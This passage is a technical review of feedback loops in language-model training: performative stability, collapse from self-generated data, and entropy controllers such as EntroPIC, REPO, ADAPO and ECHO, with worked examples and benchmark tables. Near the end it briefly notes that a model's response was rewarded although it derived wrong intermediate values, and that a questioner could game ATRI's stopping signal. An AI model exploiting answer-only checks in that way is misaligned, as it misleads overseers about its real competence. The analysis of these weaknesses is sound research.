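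Ordinary gradient descent has low enough regret for convex losses, which have a single valley. Its guaranteed error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the number of models a developer must deploy to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of 1/error. That is about 70 models for ten parameters and an error of 0.001, but billions for a billion parameters. This reduction also matters less in reinforcement learning, where deploying a model just means sampling the next batch of rollouts.

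This kind of stability gives up a good deal:

- It applies to a random mixture. The last model, which a developer would normally release, may not be stable. A related result in the second paper lets a developer average the mixture's weights into one stable model, but only if the sensitivity is no greater than the curvature divided by the smoothness constant.
- It compares the mixture with other models only on data that the mixture brought about. Farina and Perdomo point to earlier examples in which stable solutions have the highest possible loss once each model is scored on its own data.
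- It doesn't require the model to be right about anything outside the loop. If a program labels each problem with the model's own answer, a model that is certain of a wrong answer has a loss of zero and is perfectly stable.

### What carries over to real training

The main assumption of these theorems fails for language models, because their losses are not convex in the weights. The second paper by Farina and Perdomo gives a nonconvex loss for which every mixture falls at least 0.25 short of stability. The loss is one minus the squared distance between prediction and outcome, so it is lower when the two are farther apart. If outcomes always equal predictions, every model has the worst possible loss on its own data, and some other model always does better on that data.

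For losses that are smooth but not convex, Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, prove the weaker result that gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient on the model's own data is small on average. This point may not be a minimum. Extra training does not remove the remaining error, which grows with the noise in the gradients and the model's influence on the data. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also concludes that exact stable points are too much to expect without convexity.

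Li and Wai also point out that the average update may not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no single quantity that training steadily lowers. Suppose a model tracks two quantities, x and y, but its influence moves their averages to x − y and x + y. The average updates are −y for x and +x for y. With very small steps, the model circles the stable point at zero without getting closer, and larger steps make it spiral outward. A developer watching only x would see regular swings and might blame a learning rate that is too high.

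Real programs also update the model a little at a time instead of retraining it fully in each round. In Hardt's recursion, suppose each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way to its fully retrained value. The stable point stays the same, but the speed changes, and sometimes the outcome does too:

| Feedback (no regularization) | Error multiplied by, full retraining | Error multiplied by, partial updates |
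|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| b = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| b = −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 |

Partial updates stabilize the loop with b = −1.5, which diverges under full retraining because each update overshoots. Traffic forecasts can behave like this, since drivers crowd onto a route that is forecast to be empty. When feedback reinforces itself, partial updates only slow the divergence. If each full update multiplies the error by 1.05, the error doubles in about 14 updates. Moving only a hundredth of the way per update stretches that to about 1,400, so a short run can look stable while the error is still growing.

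Li and Wai find that making several updates before deploying the new model reduces the remaining error. Reinforcement learning programs do something similar when they take several steps on one batch of rollouts, but in the entropy experiments described earlier, this pushed entropy further up or down. The theorem assumes a fixed loss and fresh samples from the last deployed model, whereas those programs reuse a batch and weight it by advantages.

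Finally, many steering signals are not themselves training data. How well the theory fits depends on what the signal controls:

- A signal that chooses examples changes the data, so the theory's basic setup applies. But a hard cut-off makes the data jump, as in the threshold example. If a program drops a problem once the success rate passes one half and the model then forgets how to solve it, the problem can go in and out of the training set indefinitely.
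- A signal that sets the reward fits if the reward counts as part of each example. In iterated training of reward models, new human comparisons supply the outside signal in every round.
- A signal that sets only the learning rate or the stopping time leaves the stable points where they are, but it can keep a run from reaching them. The plateau rule worked through at the start stalled at a loss of 0.92 although zero was within reach. A model that has stopped changing is therefore not necessarily at a stable point.

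The exact thresholds can't be applied to a large network, because nobody can compute a single sensitivity or curvature for one. But close to a fixed point, a smooth loop still behaves like the recursion, possibly with several interacting quantities, and small errors die out or grow depending on the strength of the feedback there. Settling is still no indication of accuracy, and a loop with no outside evidence can draw only on what the starting model already contained.

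### Mixing real and generated text

Training on a mixture of real and model-generated text comes closest to the theory, because one model's output becomes part of the next model's training data. Hardt assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit the data exactly. The next model's probabilities are then a weighted average of those in real text and those of the current model, so each round multiplies the error by the fraction of the text that is generated. If a word has a probability of 0.5 in real text and 0.7 under the model, and 90 percent of the text is generated, the error falls from 0.20 to 0.18 after one round and to 0.07 after ten.

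The real share can even shrink over time, provided the shares add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, so it approaches zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, the error never falls below half its original size.

With no real text, the error is multiplied by 1 and the ideal model never changes, but actual models get worse. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained two models for five generations on only their own text, alongside controls that received the same amount of real text. By the end, perplexity on held-out real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B. One likely reason is that each model learns from a finite sample. A phrasing with a probability of 0.001 has a 37 percent chance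 of being absent from 1,000 generated texts, which would leave the next model with no example of it.

A little real text can prevent this. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, fine-tuned a pretrained model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text, its own text, or both. With only its own text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its perplexity on real text kept rising. With 10 percent real text, its output stayed varied and its perplexity kept falling. The experiment used one small model and three mixtures, so it doesn't show that 10 percent is enough in general.

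Keeping all the old text makes recovery much slower. If each round adds one part real text and nine parts generated text and discards nothing, the error in Hardt's calculation falls in proportion to t^(−0.1). Halving it then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed, compared with seven more rounds if each batch replaces the last. But with replacement, each model depends on a single batch, so sampling errors never fully average out, which the calculation doesn't account for.

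Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, account for sampling error in a model that keeps all its data and estimates only the mean and spread of a bell curve. They reach a similar criterion, that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when the new real data's share of the whole pool, summed over all rounds, is infinite. If less than half of each batch is generated, the mean converges as fast as with real data alone. Above half, convergence slows and can become arbitrarily slow. The more general theorem of Wang, Niu and Li is consistent with this. If a learner's error would normally fall as t^(−0.5), it still does with 60 percent real text, but with 10 percent the guarantee is only t^(−0.1).

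These results hold only if the real text is unbiased. Wang, Niu and Li show that if the text has a fixed bias, the loop converges to the biased distribution. A checker that consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer could have a similar effect in reinforcement learning.

They also leave selection and reward models outside their theory, and a simple filter shows why that matters. Suppose the correct answer to a question appears in 60 percent of real texts and a wrong one in the rest. The program samples two answers at a time from the model and keeps them only if they agree. A model that gives the correct answer with probability p then produces training text in which its share is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). The table shows where the model's probability of the correct answer settles:

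| Training text | Starting from 0.20 | Starting from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% real, generated text unfiltered | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% real, generated text filtered | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 60% real, generated text filtered | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Near an even split, the filter doubles the model's distance from 0.5, turning a preference of 0.51 into 0.52. With 90 percent generated text, the feedback strength near the middle is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the model moves further towards whichever answer it already favoured. With 40 percent generated text, the feedback strength is 0.8, and the model settles at the same preference wherever it starts. If there were no filter, any fixed share of real text would eventually correct the model, but with the filter, more than half of the text must be real to guarantee a single stable point. Even then, the model ends up more confident than the real text warrants.

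## Controlling entropy with feedback

A training loop can settle at an entropy too low for further exploration, or fail to settle. To prevent this, developers can add a second loop in which a controller measures entropy at each step, compares it with a chosen value (the set point), and adjusts the next update to reduce the difference.

### Proportional and integral control

Suppose the set point is 0.30 nats and ordinary training lowers entropy by 0.005 nats per step. A proportional controller corrects entropy in proportion to the current error, which is the measured entropy minus the set point. If it removes half of the error at each step, entropy settles at 0.29 nats, where the error is −0.01 and the correction of +0.005 exactly offsets the fall. The controller can't close the remaining gap, because without an error it would make no correction and entropy would fall again.

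An integral controller responds to the sum of all the errors so far. While entropy stays below the set point, the sum becomes more negative and the correction grows. If the controller also corrects by a tenth of the sum, the sum settles at −0.05, which supplies the whole correction of +0.005 and returns entropy to 0.30. Because the sum takes time to shrink again, entropy often overshoots.

Reinforcement learning has used similar controllers for years. The 2017 paper that introduced PPO described a rule that doubles the coefficient of the KL penalty when the divergence exceeds 1.5 times its target, and halves it when the divergence falls below two thirds of the target. A 2018 version of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm used mainly in robotics, raises the weight of an entropy bonus while entropy is below its target and lowers it while entropy is above. These changes accumulate, so the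 rule acts much like integral control. A fixed entropy bonus has no such feedback because its weight doesn't change with the entropy.

### EntroPIC

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, applied both kinds of control to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). At each step, their program computes a coefficient:

α = Kp × error + Ki × sum of earlier errors

The gains Kp and Ki set the strength of the controller's two parts. The program multiplies updates from right answers by 1 + α and updates from wrong answers by 1 − α. Suppose the gains have their default values of Kp = 1 and Ki = 0.01, the target entropy is 0.10, the measured entropy is 0.15, and earlier errors add up to 2. Then α is 1 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.07, so right answers get a weight of 1.07 and wrong answers get 0.93.

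Giving more weight to right answers lowers entropy only if their tokens were already probable, because rewarding an improbable token raises entropy. The final version therefore changes the weights only for tokens with a probability above 0.95. Yang and colleagues also tested changing the weights for all tokens and for those above 0.5, but the 0.95 threshold kept entropy steadiest.

With an α of 0.07, the reweighting adds 0.07 to the advantages of these confident tokens, so 1 becomes 1.07 and −1 becomes −0.93. The controller makes every confident token more probable when entropy is too high and less probable when it is too low, whether or not the answer was right. The "affirmative nudge" that stabilized online RLHF had a similar form, but its size was fixed and it applied to every token.

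The sign of α matters because the wrong sign would drive entropy further from the target. One passage in the paper's appendix has this error, with α rising when entropy falls, but the formula and the published code have the correct sign.

### When the controller is stable

The stability proof assumes that an adjustment of α lowers entropy by C × α, where the response C stays constant. With a = 1 − C·Kp and b = C·Ki, the error follows a short recursion:

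next error = a × error − b × sum

The controller then adds the new error to the sum. The table shows the error in thousandths of a nat for Kp = 0.5 and Ki = 0.1, with the error and the sum both starting at 10.

| Step | C = 0.1 | C = 1 | C = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 4.0 | −17.0 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 0.6 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 8.0 | −1.2 | −38.3 |
| 4 | 7.3 | −1.9 | 57.3 |
| 5 | 6.5 | −2.1 | −88.0 |

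With C = 1, entropy overshoots by about a fifth of the original error, and then the error dies out. With C = 4.5, each correction is too large and the error grows by about half at every step. In a real run, the error would swing between limits instead of growing forever, because the code keeps α between −1 and 1.

At the boundary between the two, the error changes sign at every step but keeps its size. The sum must then alternate too, so it equals half the error. Substituting this into the recursion gives a − b/2 = −1, or C = 4/(2Kp + Ki). This limit on C is about 3.6 for the gains in the table and 2.0 for EntroPIC's defaults.

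With a weak response (C = 0.1), entropy approaches the target slowly while the sum keeps growing, so entropy overshoots. The error crosses zero at about step 13 and reaches −5.2 at step 26, half the size of the original error.

Training can change C during a run because C depends on the learning rate, the size of the advantages and how certain the model already is. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and the likelier one is rewarded. The entropy term from the earlier formula is 0.014 when that token has a probability of 0.95, but 0.0009 when it has a probability of 0.99. The same push therefore has about a fifteenth of the effect at the higher probability, although more tokens pass EntroPIC's threshold as the model grows more certain.

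Changes in C can make a well-tuned controller unstable. Suppose C falls from 1 to 0.1 as entropy collapses, and the developer raises both gains tenfold to compensate. The controller then behaves as it did at first, but the limit on C has dropped from 3.6 to 0.36. If entropy recovers and C returns to 1, C exceeds the new limit and the controller becomes unstable.

Yang and colleagues also prove that proportional control is enough when every update uses fresh rollouts. The proof assumes ordinary training leaves entropy unchanged at the set point. The covariance rule implies that training usually does change it, and in their uncontrolled run entropy fell sharply after 1,000 steps. Proportional control should therefore leave a gap between entropy and the set point even with fresh rollouts, as in the example that settled at 0.29.

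The published code has another weakness, called windup. It keeps adding errors to the sum after α reaches its limit. If entropy stays 0.3 nats too high for 500 steps, the sum reaches 150, and the integral part alone would put α at 1.5. If entropy then drops to 0.05 below the target and stays there, α remains at 1 for another 900 steps and keeps pushing entropy down. The usual fix is to stop adding to the sum while the controller is at its limit.

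### Results with EntroPIC

The main experiments started with light supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B-Base, then trained the model on mathematics with an entropy target of 0.1. A 2,000-step run used about a million prompts and 20,000 GPU-hours. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 4 or 32 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

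| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts, GRPO | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Fresh rollouts, adaptive entropy bonus (AEC) | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| Fresh rollouts, EntroPIC | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Four updates per batch, GRPO | 49.3% | 69.4% |
| Four updates per batch, proportional control only | 52.2% | 72.2% |
| Four updates per batch, EntroPIC | 54.7% | 73.2% |

With four updates per batch, only the full controller held entropy at the target, as the theory predicts. The evidence on accuracy is less certain, because the tables don't report the spread across repeated runs. In a separate comparison of targets, the same target of 0.1 gave 57.4 percent accuracy, and the model solved 72.5 percent of problems at least once, which is 4.5 points lower than in the main comparison.

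Raising the target to 0.3 in that comparison lowered accuracy to 56.0 percent but raised the share of problems solved at least once to 75.5 percent. This trade-off is plausible, since more varied attempts cover more problems. But the two results for the target of 0.1 differ from each other by almost as much as this change in accuracy (1.3 points), and by more in the share solved at least once (4.5 points).

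Another group's test was less favourable to EntroPIC. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several methods. EntroPIC averaged 46.6 percent over three benchmarks, compared with 47.2 percent for GRPO, though it solved a slightly larger share of problems at least once (75.3 against 74.0 percent). Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the settings. Yang and colleagues note that someone has to choose the target entropy, and that the method may add little where fresh rollouts already keep entropy stable.

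### REPO and ADAPO

EntroPIC acts on confident tokens, whereas REPO, a method from Apple, acts most strongly on low-probability ones. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) propose REPO in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. It changes each token's advantage according to the token's probability p. The version they tested, REPO-R, multiplies the advantage by 1 − ζ ln p in right answers and by 1 + ζ ln p in wrong ones. With ζ = 0.05, a token with probability 0.01 gets an advantage of 1.23 instead of 1 in a right answer, and −0.77 instead of −1 in a wrong one. The advantage of a token with probability 0.9 barely changes.

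The program doubles ζ after each round of rollouts in which entropy is below its initial value and halves it when entropy is above. Once ζ becomes very small, its sign flips and it pushes entropy the other way. The rule responds to the direction of the error but not its size. In the range that Petrenko and colleagues used, going from the strongest push in one direction to the strongest in the other takes 18 rounds, so entropy can overshoot in the meantime.

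The second method, ADAPO, adjusts the upper clipping limit. DAPO lets a token's probability rise by up to 28 percent, or fall by up to 20 percent, before clipping stops further changes. ADAPO raises the upper limit by 5 percent per round while entropy is too low, to a maximum of 32 percent, and lowers it while entropy is too high, to a minimum of 20 percent.

Petrenko and colleagues tested both methods on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps. These are averages over three runs of Qwen3-32B, with the change in entropy at the best checkpoint:

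| Method | Normal tasks completed | Challenge tasks completed | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% | 46% | −57% |
| GRPO with an adaptive entropy bonus | 71% | 49% | +27% |
| REPO-R | 73% | 54% | +7% |
| DAPO | 73% | 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 78% | 58% | +102% |
| RLOO, fresh rollouts, no controller | 77% | 61% | −36% |

Both controllers did better than the methods they modify. But ADAPO didn't keep entropy at its set point, and entropy doubled. RLOO, which uses fresh rollouts for every update, had the best score on the challenge tasks while losing a third of its entropy. Fresh rollouts may therefore matter as much as a controller, but waiting for them before each update slows training on large clusters.

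On AIME, the controllers made less difference. With the 32B model, GRPO scored 51 and 36 percent on the 2024 and 2025 problems without a controller, and 49 and 35 percent with REPO-R. ADAPO scored 46 and 34 percent, slightly better than DAPO's 43 and 31 percent. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models had already been trained heavily on such problems and had little left to explore.

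They also found that rounding can determine whether entropy rises or falls. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before the clipping test, which compares ratios of probabilities. Rounding errors of +0.1 and −0.1 in the logarithm multiply the ratio by 1.105 and 0.905, for an average of 1.005, so errors that cancel in the logarithm still raise the ratio on average. Tokens whose probabilities are rising therefore reach the upper clipping limit too early, and entropy falls. The rounding changed the clipping of fewer than one token in a thousand, but when the researchers removed it and trained in a more precise number format, entropy in a DAPO run with the 8B model rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

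An integral controller would compensate for much of such an error. The entropy chart would then look normal while the fault stayed in the program, so developers should also monitor the size of the controller's correction.

### Discarding answers to follow a schedule

Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, regulates entropy by choosing which answers to train on. When entropy falls below a lower limit, it discards the answers with positive advantages and trains on the rest. When entropy exceeds an upper limit, it discards the answers with negative advantages instead. Between the limits, it uses every answer. For example, if six of eight answers are right and entropy is too low, the update uses only the two wrong ones.

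This changes entropy within a few steps, so the researchers could compare different entropy schedules. Training became unstable after about 200,000 samples with a fixed target of 0.5. It stayed stable when the target fell gradually from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, and accuracy was still improving after 400,000 samples. A linear decline did slightly better than a cosine-shaped one.

Li and colleagues attribute the instability to a shortage of wrong answers late in training. A group of eight answers contains four wrong ones on average at a success rate of 50 percent, but only 0.4 at 95 percent, so each update that raises entropy then depends on very few examples. The instability may therefore come from discarding answers rather than from keeping the target constant. EntroPIC held a constant target over about a million prompts, though at 0.1 nats instead of 0.5.

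On Qwen3-4B-Base, Entrocraft raised GRPO's average accuracy from 47.2 to 53.5 percent, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 74.0 to 78.2 percent. Accuracy rose by only 1.9 points for the 8B model and 1.2 points for the 14B model. The benefit may shrink with size, but it also depends on the base model, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 5.1 points.

### Replay controlled by entropy on fixed text

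Supervised fine-tuning can use entropy to limit forgetting. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*, mix new training data with general instructions, called anchor data. Their method, ECHO, records the model's entropy on the anchor data before training. During training, it weights the anchor loss by 0.5 plus five times the absolute change in that entropy, up to a maximum of 10. A drift of 0.06 nats raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.8.

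The model doesn't write the anchor text, so changes in this reading come from the model rather than from a shift in its data. Individual batches still differ, so ECHO smooths the reading to reduce noise. Smoothing also delays the response, and after a sudden shift the smoothed reading takes seven steps to move halfway to its new level.

Entropy is used here in place of the KL divergence from the original model because it takes less compute to measure. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy minus the current model's entropy, and only the cross-entropy requires running the original model. Across 32 short runs, entropy changed 1.54 times as much as the cross-entropy during training, on average. Early drift in entropy also had a correlation of −0.62 with later scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The reported p-value of 0.014 fits about 15 runs rather than 32, so the evidence for that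 link is hard to judge.

| Llama-3.2-3B, single runs | Mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.8% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.8% | 48.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| ECHO | 59.3% | 51.5% |

ECHO avoided about 40 percent of the loss in general knowledge without reducing accuracy in mathematics. The KL penalty avoided almost 90 percent of the loss but reduced accuracy in mathematics by about 3.5 points.

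ECHO uses the absolute change in entropy, so it adds replay whether entropy rises or falls. But more replay would usually make the model more certain of the anchor text, which lowers entropy. If entropy had already fallen below the reference value, the extra replay could push it lower still, and the controller would respond with more replay. In the run that Wu and colleagues show, the replay weight rose sharply at the start and then settled, so this feedback did not keep escalating.

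### One practitioner's log

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a search agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model. Entropy collapsed at about step 30 in the first version, then exploded in the second and third after changes meant to fix the collapse. In the fourth, raising the upper clipping limit was not enough. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and entropy oscillated with shrinking amplitude.

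This is a case report on one small model and one task, so we can't tell from it how often a fix for collapse leads to an explosion. It does illustrate control by hand, since the developer changed the settings only after seeing a run fail. Such long delays make overshooting more likely. Verma ranks the fifth version highest, but two evaluations of it give average scores of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and the book doesn't resolve the difference.

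### Stopping and rolling back

A controller can also end the run. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that train for many rounds on questions and answers they write themselves. After each round, its method, ATRI, fits a small language model to that round's text, then measures how much higher the small model's loss is on the next round's text. This difference is the information gain. ATRI stops training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

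In a 15-round test of an existing system, R-Zero, the gain reached zero at round 3 and stayed near zero, while accuracy peaked at round 4. The rule would have stopped training close to the peak. Four other signals, including the policy's entropy, fluctuated without giving a clear warning. Wang and colleagues report that the gain also gave warning of a decline in five other methods.

If the small model fits the old text exactly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. For example, three phrases might have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the old text. If these become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 in the new text, the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.52 and the gain is −0.29. If the three phrases are instead equally common in the new text, the loss rises to 1.42 and the gain is +0.62. The measure therefore detects narrowing well, but it counts random text as new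 information.

ATRI also multiplies each example's advantage by the example's gain if that gain is positive, and ignores the example otherwise. This favours text that the small model predicts poorly. A questioner trained this way could keep the gain high by writing odd questions, which would make the stopping rule less reliable.

Rollback is a milder response than stopping. The program regularly tests the model on a validation probe, a fixed set of held-out problems, and returns to an earlier checkpoint if accuracy falls too far. How well this works depends largely on the size of the probe. Suppose the program rolls back after a five-point fall, and an unchanged model has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem at each test. Chance alone would trigger a rollback about a third of the time with 36 problems and about 6 percent of the time with 500.

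Verma's log shows the related risk of choosing the best checkpoint with a small test. With about 36 questions in each set, one checkpoint scored 66.7 percent on trivia questions and 41.7 percent on search queries. With 500 in each, it scored 55.6 and 35.0 percent.

A rollback should restore the controller's state as well as the model's weights. If the program keeps the sum of errors from the failed run, the restored model immediately gets corrections meant for the failed one. Something else, such as the learning rate or the set point, also has to change, or the program resumes under the conditions that led to the failure.

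### Whether constant entropy preserves useful variety

The main objection to these controllers is that average entropy can stay constant while the model loses the variety that helps it solve problems. In the earlier example, routine tokens make up 80 percent of the text and have an entropy of 0.10. Choice points make up the other 20 percent and have an entropy of 1.10, so the average is 0.30. If entropy rises to 0.25 at routine tokens and falls to 0.50 at choice points, the average is still 0.30, but the model now considers fewer approaches.

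EntroPIC seems especially open to this objection because it adjusts only tokens with a probability above 0.95. When entropy is too low, it lowers the model's confidence in nearly certain tokens but does not directly affect the choice points. REPO-R's emphasis on rare tokens looks better targeted, although a rare token in a correct answer may just be an unusual word.

Predictions can differ even when their entropy is equal. If the probabilities of "mat" and "roof" swap from 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.7, entropy stays at 0.80 nats, but the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is 1.17 nats. Wu and colleagues describe matching entropy as necessary but not sufficient for staying close to the original model, and use it only as a feedback signal.

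Yang and colleagues reply that their models solved more problems at least once and used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" more often, which they interpret as trying other lines of reasoning. The words are weak evidence. In the example they print, the model has to find three values of k and add them up. It changes approach several times, then gives 46, 72 and 122 without deriving them, for a total of 240. The correct values are 8, 32 and 200, which also add up to 240, so a program that checks only the final answer would reward this response.

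Petrenko and colleagues tested this more directly by training Qwen3-8B on AppWorld or AIME problems and then continuing on the other task. Models that had lost entropy under GRPO learned the second task less well than models first trained with DAPO or REPO-R. The result held in both orders, on average over three seeds. This supports the idea that entropy helps a model keep learning, though the methods differ in more than their effect on entropy.

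Li and colleagues' best schedule lets entropy fall, so they don't argue for holding it constant. Their results and the AppWorld results suggest that how much exploration is needed differs between tasks and stages of training, so an entropy target that works early in a run may be wrong later.

One option is cascade control, in which a slow outer loop sets the target for a fast inner loop. The inner loop would correct entropy toward its target at every step. Every few hundred steps, the outer loop would measure the share of held-out problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts, and change the entropy target if that share fell. This share reflects useful variety better than entropy does, because an unusual attempt counts only if its answer is right.
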